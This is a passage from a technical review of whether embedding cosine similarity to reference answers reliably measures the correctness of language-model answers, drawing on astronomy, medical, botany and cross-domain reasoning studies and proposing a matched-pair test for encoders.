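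The cosine can also hide a gain from specialisation. Lama and colleagues treat Llama 3.1 70B as the nearest general equivalent of AstroSage 70B. AstroSage scores higher than Llama on correctness, 0.33 against 0.26, but lower on cosine.

#### Recomputing the correlation

The correlation depends heavily on a few models. Across all 14 models in the paper's main table, it is 0.65. It falls to 0.54 without the three models with the lowest cosines, and to 0.35 if Llama 3.2 1B is also left out.

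The table mixes two sets of questions, which may explain why the first figure is 0.65 rather than the published 0.66. GPT-5.5 and the three Gemma models can process images. Their correctness is available only for the 204 text questions, but their cosines apparently cover all 300. The pattern is the same without these four models. Among the ten that answered only the text questions, the correlation is 0.64, and it falls to 0.42 without the three lowest.

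Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found more extreme cases in machine translation. In one, an embedding-based metric correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across 22 English–German systems. When they removed two systems that people had rated far below the rest, the correlation fell to −0.01. Almost any metric can distinguish a terrible system from better ones, so one or two terrible systems are enough to produce a high correlation.

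Mathur and colleagues removed systems based on their human ratings, since removing them by metric score could discard evidence of the metric's mistakes. Leaving out the astronomy models with the lowest cosines could discard such evidence too. It also narrows the range of cosines, which tends to lower a correlation. If we instead keep the eight models with correctness above 0.25, the correlation is −0.22. That also narrows the range, and eight models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative.

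Five of the ten models in the table have a correctness above 0.25, and the other five are at 0.12 or below. The cosine correctly ranks all 25 pairs made up of one model from the better group and one from the worse group. Within the better group, it ranks only 4 of the 10 pairs correctly, fewer than the 5 expected by chance. Within the worse group, it ranks 8 of the 10 pairs correctly.

In this study, a low cosine identified models that could hardly answer anything, though it may partly have identified models that didn't answer in the expected form. The table labels the other Llama models "Instruct" but not Llama 3.1 8B, so this may be the base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. That would also explain why it did worse than a model with an eighth of its parameters. Among the models that could answer more, the cosine failed to distinguish even a correctness of 0.26 from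 one of 0.68.

#### Does the result depend on the judge?

GPT-5 is not an expert, and it belongs to the same family as three of the models it graded. Lama and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the text answers of five of the stronger models, excluding Claude. The two judges gave the same mark to between 61% (GPT-OSS 20B) and 88% (GPT-OSS 120B) of each model's answers.

Some scores changed considerably when Claude regraded the answers. GPT-OSS 20B, which had been tied with AstroSage 70B, rose from 0.33 to 0.49 and moved well ahead of it. The most important comparison here, between AstroSage 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed. Claude gave them 0.36 and 0.67, so the specialised model still had only about half the correctness of the general one. Claude didn't regrade Llama 3.1 70B, so Llama's low correctness score comes from GPT-5 alone.

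Lama and colleagues acknowledge that a second judge can't replace expert grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports correlations between judge models and experts from 13 studies, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. According to the same review, correlation only shows whether the judge ranks answers as the experts do. A judge that marks everything half a grade too high can still correlate perfectly. A team that uses a judge model to validate its similarity scores should therefore first have experts check a sample of the judge's grades.

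### Step-by-step grading in medicine

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study for a comparison with human experts. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, contains 500 difficult questions from ten areas of medicine. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their reasoning.

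Medical experts graded each explanation by the share of necessary steps it contained. If a question needed five steps and the model's explanation contained three, the grade was 0.6. Zhou and colleagues compared these grades with five text-similarity measures and with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. They ran the judge once without the experts' reasoning and once with it. In the second version, the judge checked for each expert step whether the model's explanation supported it:

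| Method | Item-level correlation with experts | Agreement on the ranking of models (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Five text-similarity measures | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without expert reasoning | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Judge with expert reasoning | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

The ranges in the middle column cover the different models and, in the first row, the different measures. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

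BERTScore gave its highest score, 0.630, to Med42-70B, which the experts rated lowest of the twelve models. It gave its lowest, 0.554, to HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, one of the three models with the best reasoning. The experts' averages ran from 0.45 to 0.76, a range about four times as wide as BERTScore's.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test the cosine between whole-answer embeddings, so their BERTScore result is only indirect evidence about it. That result agrees with the weak to moderate correlations that Yim and colleagues found for BERTScore on other medical questions. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested cosine similarity and five other automatic measures in *Developing foundations for biomedical knowledgebases from literature using large language models*. Two people scored what language models had extracted from papers on cancer biomarkers, and all six measures showed low consistency with their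 scores. That test covered only nine papers, and many of the answers were short.

The judge's advantage in MedThink-Bench comes partly from the design. The experts graded the share of required reasoning steps that an explanation contained, and the judge with expert reasoning calculated almost the same thing, while the similarity measures had no list of steps to work from. This grading also ignores false statements that a model adds to the required steps. The comparison is still relevant to a team that scores paragraphs against expert answers, because such a team needs to detect explanations that lack the essential step.

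The twelve medical models were also closer in quality than the astronomy models. Even the worst had an expert rating of 0.45, so there was no very poor model for the similarity measures to identify. That may be one reason why the measures failed to rank the models here, whereas the cosine had some success in astronomy.

### Accuracy gains in the hepatitis C study

The earlier study by Kresevic and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4 Turbo, in six set-ups. The first had no access to the treatment guidelines for hepatitis C. The next ones added the guidelines, cleaned up the text and converted the tables, gave the whole document a consistent structure, and told the model how to read it. The last also included 54 sample questions with answers. The model answered 20 questions five times in each set-up, and the two specialists marked an answer correct only if it was completely accurate. One of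 the specialists had written the reference answers, which the other had approved. The similarity score is based on cosine similarity:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 43% | 0.939 |
| Guidelines added | 67% | 0.954 |
| Text cleaned, tables converted | 78% | 0.956 |
| Consistent structure | 90% | 0.956 |
| Reading instructions | 99% | 0.957 |
| Sample answers | 99% | 0.958 |

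Kresevic and colleagues write that the similarity measures showed no clear correlation with accuracy once the model had the guidelines. This slightly understates how well the cosine-based score tracked accuracy. The score never fell when accuracy rose, and its correlation with accuracy across the six set-ups is 0.90. However, METEOR, a measure based on matching words, fell from 0.429 to 0.408 while accuracy rose from 78% to 90%.

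The similarity score changed little as accuracy improved. Adding the guidelines raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and the similarity score by 0.015. Later improvements, up to the set-up that first reached 99%, raised accuracy by another 32 points but the similarity score by only 0.003. Single answers had a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the standard error of a difference between two set-ups is about 0.002 even if we treat all 100 answers as independent. A team judging by this score alone could easily conclude that the later changes had improved nothing, although they had reduced wrong answers from one in three to one in a hundred.

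The first rise may also be partly due to wording, because the guidelines gave the model phrases that the specialists had probably used too. If so, the score mainly reflected that the model had started using the guidelines, and was a much weaker measure of whether it had interpreted them correctly.

### How large a gap has to be

The evidence supports using the similarity score to find large differences between weak and strong models. The score can show that a model gives irrelevant answers, that a training run has gone badly wrong or that a retrieval system has started to supply the right documents. The evidence doesn't support using the score to choose between two competent models whose scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. In the astronomy study, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.028 higher than GPT-OSS 120B, but its correctness was well under half that of GPT-OSS 120B.

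Most published comparisons are between systems with similar scores. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed papers on news summarisation and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human rankings. BERTScore also did much worse on pairs of similar quality than on all pairs.

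No fixed number separates a large gap from a small one, because each encoder has its own scale. A gap of 0.015 accompanied a big improvement in the hepatitis C study, while in astronomy a model that scored 0.028 higher was actually worse. A team can look for its own threshold by plotting, for every pair of models it has graded, the difference in average cosine against the difference in expert grades. Four models give only six pairs, but the team can add more by including versions of the model saved at different stages of training. These versions also make a realistic test, because neighbouring ones are usually close in quality.

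The cosines in such a plot should come from the whole test set, even if the experts graded only part of it. Deutsch and colleagues computed automatic scores on the full test set instead of only the graded summaries, which narrowed the confidence intervals for model-level correlation by an average of 16% on one dataset and 51% on another. Before this change, the intervals were often very wide. For one word-overlap measure, 16 systems with 100 graded summaries each gave an interval from −0.09 to 0.84.

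Even a weak score can help if the evaluator combines it with the expert grades. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of two systems. The estimate starts from the experts' grades and uses the automatic scores to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

estimated gap = expert gap on graded questions + λ × (cosine gap on ungraded questions − cosine gap on graded questions)

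The evaluator uses the graded answers to estimate λ, the factor that converts cosines into grades. Suppose experts grade two models on 50 of 200 questions. On those 50, the first model leads by 0.10 in correctness and 0.03 in cosine. On the other 150, it leads by 0.05 in cosine, so the graded questions were apparently a little unfavourable to it. If λ is 2, the estimated gap in correctness is 0.10 + 2 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.14.

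If the encoder systematically favours one model, the bias affects both cosine gaps equally and cancels out, as long as the graded questions are a random sample. The cosine can therefore make the estimate more precise without biasing it. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the two models' difference in grade correlates with their difference in cosine across questions. When ungraded questions far outnumber graded ones, the share of expert grading saved is roughly the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the grading, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%.

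## Wrong answers that score high and right answers that score low

Reversing a claim usually changes a word or two, while restating it correctly may change nearly every word. The essential claim in the earlier question about atomic layer deposition was "Growth stops once all the surface sites have reacted." One model answers "Growth continues once all the surface sites have reacted", which is wrong. Another answers "The film gets no thicker after every reactive group is used up", which is right. The wrong answer and the reference share eight of their ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.80. The right answer and the reference share only one of their twenty, "the", an overlap of 0.05.

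Encoders work from the words of a text, so shared words tend to raise the cosine, and the wrong answer can be closer to the reference than the right one. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the same pattern in a set of test sentences, where reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentence and complete restatements about 0.06.

An answer can go wrong through a small change in several ways:

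| Error | Reference answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Copper does not react with dilute hydrochloric acid. | Copper reacts with dilute hydrochloric acid. |
| Number or unit | Each cycle adds 0.1 nanometres of film. | Each cycle adds 0.1 micrometres of film. |
| Weakened requirement | Operators must flush the reactor between the two gases. | Operators may flush the reactor between the two gases. |
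| Reversed cause | Lack of iodine causes goitre. | Goitre causes lack of iodine. |
| Swapped substance | Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin more strongly than oxygen does. | Carbon dioxide binds to haemoglobin more strongly than oxygen does. |
| Omitted condition | The drug is safe for patients with healthy kidneys. | The drug is safe for patients. |

The two sentences about goitre contain exactly the same words, so a measure that ignores word order would give them a perfect score. Researchers have studied negation and numbers much more than the other four errors.

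### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine encoders to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost identical in meaning. With eight of the encoders, the negated version had a higher cosine similarity to the headline than the paraphrase did (0.96 against 0.88 for bge-base, for example). With the ninth, both scored 0.95.

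Encoders did better on a full test set of such triples. Eight recent encoders gave the paraphrase a higher cosine than the negated copy 77% of the time on average, and the best did so 84% of the time. A harder test combines negation with antonyms and offers three candidates, so random guessing would score 33%. The same eight encoders averaged 59% on this test, while all-mpnet-base-v2, an older and still popular encoder, scored 31%.

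Results from before 2025 are mostly worse. Frias cites a 2019 biomedical study in which every model gave negated and antonym pairs higher scores than pairs that really were similar. Metrics trained on human ratings also had this problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which one such metric, BLEURT-20, scored a negated sentence at 0.67.

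Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 encoders on triples of an original sentence, a paraphrase and an altered version. The altered version scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when it contained an antonym and in 29% when it contained a negation. all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger relative of the encoder in the photocatalyst study, got a combined accuracy score of 0.92 when the paraphrases stayed close to the original, but only 0.56 when they used freer wording.

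The cross-lingual test in *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this advantage for the altered sentence. It compares an English sentence and its altered version with a translation of the original, so neither English sentence shares many words with the translation. Negation was the easiest of four error types in this test but among the hardest in *Sentence Smith*. Encoders therefore seem to register negation to some extent, but shared words often have a greater effect on the score. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different sets of encoders and filtered their sentences differently.

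Long answers make a single wrong sentence harder to detect. Michail and colleagues altered one sentence in each text, and accuracy was 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences gave a cosine of 0.98. In an expert answer of 300 words, a missing "not" is an even smaller part of the text.

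### Numbers and units

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6 was at chance. This task is harder than scoring against a reference answer, because the encoder has to reflect that 20 is more than 15.

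A test by Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, seems to give the opposite result, but the encoder only had to pick up matching characters. They took pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences that contradict each other, usually because an editor had changed a number. They paraphrased both sentences of each pair, keeping every number and name exactly as it was, and used bge-base to compare each paraphrase with the two originals. The contradicting sentence got the higher cosine only 1.2% of the time.

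Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on measurements whose true distances are known. When two measurements were compared with a third, the encoders gave the nearer one the higher cosine similarity 68% of the time on average. Two popular encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". For 19 of the 24, the cosine similarity between two numbers depended more on how similar their digits looked than on how close their values were. Newer and larger encoders were not clearly better.

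Cosine similarity can reflect whether two texts contain the same digits, but it is a poor measure of how far apart two quantities are. If the reference gives 0.1 nanometres, the correct answer "1 ångström" can score low because it shares neither the digits nor the unit. An answer of "0.1 micrometres" can score high because it keeps the digits, even though it is wrong by a factor of a thousand. In 2022, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that cross-encoder scores also diverged from human labels on amounts, dates and years.

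### Weakened requirements, reversed causes and omitted conditions

The evidence on weakened requirements comes from one encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5. Frias used it to compare instructions with faithful rewrites and with altered versions in which "must" had become "should". In one set of texts, the encoder placed every weakened version closer to the original than every faithful rewrite. In a second set, it did so in 88% of comparisons. It did almost as badly on changed quantities and was closer to chance on negation. The altered versions generally shared more words with the originals than the faithful rewrites did, which may account for much of the result.

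The closest evidence on reversed causes comes from *Sentence Smith*, which swaps roles to turn "the snake bites the tiger" into "the tiger bites the snake". The swapped sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 21% of cases, compared with only 10% for sentences with a detail deleted. But Li and colleagues kept an altered sentence only if a classifier was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Dropping "with healthy kidneys" from a sentence about a drug's safety doesn't contradict the original, so their test probably contains few omissions of this kind.

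None of these studies reports a separate result for swapped substances. Changed names make up 21% of Banerjee and Usbeck's test, but again the paraphrase repeated the right name exactly. An answer that used a synonym or a chemical formula instead would be a harder case.

### Separating meaning from word overlap

If the wrong sentences in a test share more words with the original than the right ones do, the result can't show whether an encoder misses the meaning or just responds strongly to shared words. Frias separated the two by writing four variants of each original sentence. For "Growth stops once all the surface sites have reacted", the variants could be:

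| | Close wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | Growth ends once all the surface sites have reacted. | The film gets no thicker after every reactive group is used up. |
| **Opposite meaning** | Growth continues once all the surface sites have reacted. | The film keeps getting thicker after every reactive group is used up. |

Both sentences in the left column have an overlap of 0.80 with the original, and both in the right column have 0.05. The number of shared words therefore can't explain any difference in cosine within a column.

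Frias applied this design to two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same, and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each task had ten original sentences, which gave 80 pairs in total. Frias scored the pairs with seven encoders, some with more than one setting, making nine configurations.

The results are AUROC values, which are the AUC described earlier written as a fraction, so chance is 0.5. For meaning, AUROC is the share of comparisons in which a variant with the same meaning has a higher cosine than one with the opposite meaning in the same column. A value below 0.5 means the wrong variants tend to score higher. For word overlap, AUROC is the share of comparisons in which a closely worded variant scores higher than a differently worded one with the same meaning.

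Every configuration scored between 0.975 and 1.000 for word overlap. Scores for meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, with medians of 0.74 and 0.73 on the two tasks. The overlap scores are high partly because the two columns are so different. When Frias compared variants with smaller differences in overlap, the overlap scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The range for meaning also makes most encoders look worse than they were, because the lowest score on each task came from the same encoder, nomic-embed-text-v1.5. The best two, bge and mxbai, did much better in a direct comparison of reversals and paraphrases with similar word overlap (about 0.72). Their AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90, so they usually scored the paraphrase higher.

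Frias then compared only the closely worded reversals with the differently worded restatements, which is how people would naturally write such a test. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. A team that tested only pairs like these would conclude that its encoder gets meaning backwards, even though the same encoders reached up to 0.815 in the balanced test.

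The audit has only ten pairs per cell, so most of the confidence intervals for single results include chance. Frias is the only author, and only one person labelled the pairs. The texts are short software and clinical instructions generated by a language model, so the figures may not hold for paragraphs of scientific explanation.

An ordinary evaluation also differs from both of Frias's comparisons because models write their answers from scratch, so a wrong answer is rarely a copy of the reference with one word changed. But some models can still share more of the reference's wording than others. A model with access to the expert's papers may repeat the expert's phrases and get one detail wrong, while a general model explains the point correctly in its own words. The similarity score is most likely to rank two models wrongly in cases like this.

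### Fixed cutoffs

LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to documents, includes a grader that by default accepts an answer when its cosine similarity to the reference reaches 0.8. Frias ran this grader on the test sentences with each of the nine configurations. Depending on the configuration, it accepted 43% to 85% of the wrong variants, and it accepted right variants only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

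These rates don't predict how many wrong answers the grader would accept in a real evaluation, because half of the wrong variants were written to copy the original's wording. The small difference between right and wrong variants is more informative, because both groups had the same mix of close and different wording.

Choosing a better cutoff would help only a little. The best cutoff for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for differently worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. A cutoff low enough to accept a correct answer in different words will also accept an answer that copies the reference's wording but reverses its meaning. Frias tried to correct for this by considering word overlap as well as the cosine. The corrected rule scored 0.75 on one set of texts, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 on another set from a separate writing session.

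### Right answers marked down in botany

Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested models that they had fine-tuned to answer questions about plants from written descriptions in French. A biodiversity expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and other qualities. BERTScore correlated with accuracy at 0.32, a little better than the word-overlap measures did. The paper gives three examples:

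| Question | Model answer compared with the reference | Accuracy | Completeness | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour are the hairs under the leaflets? | Right, with extra true details about the hairs | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| What is the base of the leaves like? | Right, without the reference's description of the leaf tip | 5 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Which organs does the description mention? | Leaves out the peduncle, a flower stalk | 5 | 4 | 0.96 |

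The expert gave the first two answers full marks for accuracy and completeness, but they had lower similarity scores than the only incomplete answer. One was fuller than the reference and the other was shorter. In the question about the leaf base, the reference answer is at fault because it describes the leaf tip, which the question didn't ask about.

Nainia and colleagues also claim that high-scoring answers can contain critical factual errors or omissions, but their three examples don't support this. None contains a factual error. The answer that scored 0.96 has a minor omission, and the expert gave it 5 out of 5 for accuracy.

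The full sample can't provide much support either, because the models made so few mistakes. Average accuracy was 4.74, so the 100 answers lost only 26 points in total, and at least 74 must have had full marks if the expert gave whole-number ratings. With so little variation in accuracy, even a good metric could have a low correlation with it. The study is useful evidence that the metric marks down right answers of a different length, but the tests with altered sentences are better evidence that wrong answers can score high.

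### Encoders trained on negation

An evaluator can replace a general encoder with one trained to separate a sentence from its negation. In 2023, Anschütz and colleagues built such an encoder, NegMPNet, by training all-mpnet-base-v2 on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentence pairs. On a benchmark of deliberate translation errors, the training raised sensitivity to negation from 0.14 to 0.65, but sensitivity to replaced numbers only from 0.01 to 0.02. The model also got worse at retrieval and clustering. They also trained a metric, NegBLEURT, whose sensitivity was 0.93 for negation and 0.09 for replaced numbers.

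Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the entries of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. Weights learned from 200 examples of the harder negation test raised the average accuracy of the eight recent encoders from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations raised it by only about 2 percentage points. The training examples should therefore resemble the errors the evaluator wants to detect.

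*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) adds examples of hedging, which is closer to the change from "must" to "may". A language model generated the training examples, and the encoder improved greatly on negation tests while keeping its general abilities. None of this shows how such encoders handle long scientific answers, or whether they detect a swapped substance. A negation-trained encoder is worth trying, but it needs the same testing as any other encoder.

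### A matched-pair test for one's own field

A team can find out in a day or two which errors its encoder misses. The test below covers one type of error at a time, so the team should start with the type that would do the most harm in its field, then repeat the test for others.

1. Take 30 essential claims from the reference answers. Call each claim A.
2. Make the smallest change that turns A into a wrong claim, B.
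3. Restate A in different words. Call this A′.
4. Introduce the same error into A′ with another small change. Call this B′.
5. Ask a second expert to confirm that A′ means the same as A, and that B and B′ are wrong.
6. Check that A′ and B′ have about the same word overlap with A, and also with B.
7. Compute the cosine of every pair.

In the film-growth example, A is "Growth stops once all the surface sites have reacted", and B replaces "stops" with "continues". A′ is "The film gets no thicker after every reactive group is used up", and B′ is the version in which the film keeps getting thicker.

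Software can draft some of the sentences. Anschütz and colleagues published a free tool that adds or removes negations. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) uses a simpler rule that inserts "not" at the first verb. Li and colleagues convert a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, change one part and generate a new sentence from the result. In a sample of 200, two human checkers found that at least 98% of the new sentences had a different meaning, although many were less fluent. Sentences with swapped substances or omitted conditions need to be written by a specialist, who knows which mistakes are plausible.

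The evaluator then counts how many claims pass each of two comparisons. A claim passes the **matched comparison** if A is closer to A′ than to B′, and B is closer to B′ than to A′. It passes the **crossed comparison** if A is closer to A′, the right restatement, than to B, the wrong near-copy.

The matched comparison needs both halves because an encoder might give A′ higher cosines than B′ whatever the reference is, for instance because B′ is clumsily written. An encoder with that preference can pass one half but never both. Banerjee and Usbeck found a similar flaw in existing tests of contradiction detection. Language models had written the contradictions in a recognisable style, and the detection methods kept between 28% and 95% of their advantage over plain cosine when an average query replaced the specific one.

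With 30 claims, the results could look like this:

| Matched | Crossed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 24 | The encoder usually detects this error, even when the wrong claim copies the reference. |
| 26 | 3 | The encoder detects the error, but shared wording outweighs it. Scores are unreliable when one model copies more of the reference's wording than another. |
| 8 | 2 | The encoder doesn't reliably detect this error. |

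Random scores would pass the matched comparison for at most about a quarter of the claims, or 7 or 8 out of 30. A result of 13 or more is unlikely to be luck. If the team uses new claims to confirm its choice of encoder, a different person should write them, because Frias's corrected rule failed when the texts changed in this way.

The team should also test whole answers, which are harder than single sentences. An expert rewords 20 complete reference answers, then makes a copy of each reworded answer with the essential claim reversed. The evaluator scores both versions against the original reference and subtracts the reversed version's cosine similarity from the correct version's. The average difference is the penalty for getting the essential claim wrong.

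Suppose reversing an answer's essential claim lowers its cosine similarity to the expert answer by 0.004 on average, and one model scores 0.02 higher than another. Even if the lower-scoring model had reversed the essential claim in every answer and the other model in none, that would explain only 0.004 of the gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as wording, length or the amount of detail. The higher-scoring model could even have made more of these errors than the other.

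## Finding failures to reason across fields

A model might be asked whether boiling instruments for the same length of time disinfects them equally well at a clinic 3,000 metres above sea level and at one on the coast. The answer combines a fact from physics, that water boils at about 90 °C at that altitude, with one from microbiology, that cooler water kills bacteria more slowly. Together they imply that the mountain clinic has to boil its instruments for longer. But a model could have learned both facts and still answer that water boils sooner at altitude, so the bacteria die sooner and the clinic can save time.

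This is a cross-domain failure, in which the model correctly answers direct questions about the relevant facts from each field but combines those facts wrongly or not at all. If the model answers that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, its wrong answer about the clinic comes from missing knowledge in one field instead.

Missing knowledge and a failure to apply knowledge need different remedies. More physics papers could fill a gap in a model's physics, but they may do nothing for a model that already knows the physics and doesn't apply it. A low score on cross-domain questions doesn't show which problem a model has, because missing knowledge alone can cause a low score. If a model knows 80% of the facts in each of two fields, and its gaps are unrelated, it has both facts for only 64% of the questions that need one from each. Even if it reasoned perfectly, its accuracy would be 16 percentage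 points lower on those questions than on questions that need only one fact.

Models also fail to combine facts within a single field. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues found in 2022 that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could answer two factual questions separately but failed the question that combined them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings that suggest one cause is that a model often retrieves the intermediate fact but doesn't use it in its later layers.

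Supplying the facts doesn't always solve the problem. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models chemistry questions that took up to four steps, and the exact paragraphs containing the answer. Even four paragraphs came to only about 750 tokens, so the models didn't have to search through long documents. Yet they did better when they had to find the evidence themselves and reason in stages, one by 25.6 percentage points.

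### Why the similarity score can miss the failure

The wrong answer about the clinic and the reference answer both mention altitude, boiling point, bacteria and treatment time, so they would be close even without the sentence that connects these concepts. Like a reversed claim, a wrong link between concepts usually lowers a long answer's similarity very little, which may be what happened with question 8 of the photocatalyst study.

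The average then dilutes whatever penalty remains, because most test sets contain few cross-domain questions. In this invented example, two models answer 40 questions, of which 8 are cross-domain:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, 32 single-field questions | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Mean similarity, 8 cross-domain questions | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| **Mean similarity, all 40 questions** | **0.716** | **0.720** |
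| Correct, 32 single-field questions | 26 | 27 |
| Correct, 8 cross-domain questions | 6 | 1 |
| Correct, all 40 questions | 32 (80%) | 28 (70%) |

Model B has the higher mean similarity but answers only one of the eight cross-domain questions correctly, while Model A answers six. On those questions, Model B's mean similarity is 0.68 and Model A's is 0.70. Because they make up only a fifth of the test, this gap lowers Model B's overall mean by just 0.004 relative to Model A's, and its lead of 0.01 on the other 32 questions outweighs that. Even if the cross-domain similarities were reported separately, readers couldn't tell from them that Model A got six questions right and Model B only one.

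Eight questions are also too few for a firm conclusion about correctness. Suppose Model A was also right on the one question that Model B got right. The models then differ on five questions, all in Model A's favour, and a two-sided sign test gives p = 2/2⁵ = 0.0625. With 24 cross-domain questions and the same success rates, the models would differ on 15, and p would be far below 0.001.

The reference answer may also leave out the link between fields. A microbiologist writing one about the clinic may put "boiling is less effective at altitude, so allow more time" and then discuss which microbes survive, leaving out the physics because it seems obvious or belongs to another subject. A model's answer can then match the reference without mentioning the lower boiling point, while an answer that explains the connection contains text that the reference lacks. A specialist from each field should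 check that the reference states the link.

### Scores by number of fields

*XDomainBench* measures how well models perform as tasks combine more fields. From 20 fields, its developers formed 24 pairs, 10 groups of three and 8 groups of four. They chose fields whose questions had similar embeddings, then checked that the combinations made sense. The 8,598 test sessions are conversations in which each question builds on the previous ones. A session counts as a success if the share of correct answers exceeds a fixed threshold.

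The developers tested 14 models on a sample of the sessions. Six were large models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the average session success of these six. The last column comes from a separate check, in which a judge model graded the answers:

| Fields combined | Success, questions with fixed answers | Success, open-world questions | Accuracy according to the judge |
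|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 25.1% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 27.9% | 26.8% |

The paper describes a "systematic reasoning collapse" that accelerates as the number of fields grows. The figures show a decline, but they mostly don't show it accelerating. On questions with fixed answers, nearly all the fall in success happens between one field and two. On open-world questions, success recovers with four fields. The judge's figures fall at every step, but the last drop is the smallest.

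The judge's column is probably the most trustworthy, because the main scores depend on how many words an answer shares with the stored one. On fixed-answer questions that combine two fields, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 28.8% of sessions and Gemma-2-2B, which has only about 2 billion parameters, in 27.6%. A test of scientific reasoning should separate those two models easily, so these scores probably depend more on wording and format than on reasoning.

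Errors early in a conversation can spoil later answers, so the developers also looked at the first question of each session alone. Accuracy was already lower when that question combined several fields. But they compared it with other questions from the same fields, not with questions about the facts it required, so a model might have failed because it lacked one of those facts. Language models wrote the sessions, and they could also have made the multi-field questions harder in ways unrelated to combining fields.

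### The same problem in two sciences

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses 144 pairs of problems to separate knowledge from reasoning. The two problems in a pair come from different sciences but have the same structure. In one pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the chemistry problem is to find the pH of a weak acid. Both require the model to recall a formula, insert the given values and calculate. If a model solves only one of the problems, it probably lacks the formula for the other.

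Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to test what models gain from reasoning at length before they answer. They compared five reasoning models, or models with a reasoning mode switched on, with standard counterparts. On 69 pairs, the reasoning version solved at least one problem that the standard version had failed. On 63 of those pairs, it solved only one such problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning should help with both problems, since the steps are identical, and conclude that reasoning modes mainly help models recall facts.

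The result of 63 out of 69 is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. A model can gain on both problems only if the standard version failed both. GPT-4o-mini, one of the standard models, solved 61.5% of the problems. If its failures were independent, about 68 pairs had exactly one failure and about 21 had two. Better reasoning could not have produced a gain on both problems in any of those 68 pairs. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts an improvement on only the harder problem as knowledge, even if it came from better reasoning.

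Many of the gains may also be due to chance. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had failed with reasoning off, but failed 20 that it had solved. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 8 and 9. Such random changes would usually affect only one problem in a pair, the pattern the paper attributes to knowledge.

No problem in this set combines two sciences, so the results don't directly measure cross-domain failure. But an evaluator can still use the design. When a model fails a question that combines physics and microbiology, the evaluator can ask it a question with the same structure from microbiology alone to check whether it also has trouble with the structure.

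### Cosine gains on generated hypotheses

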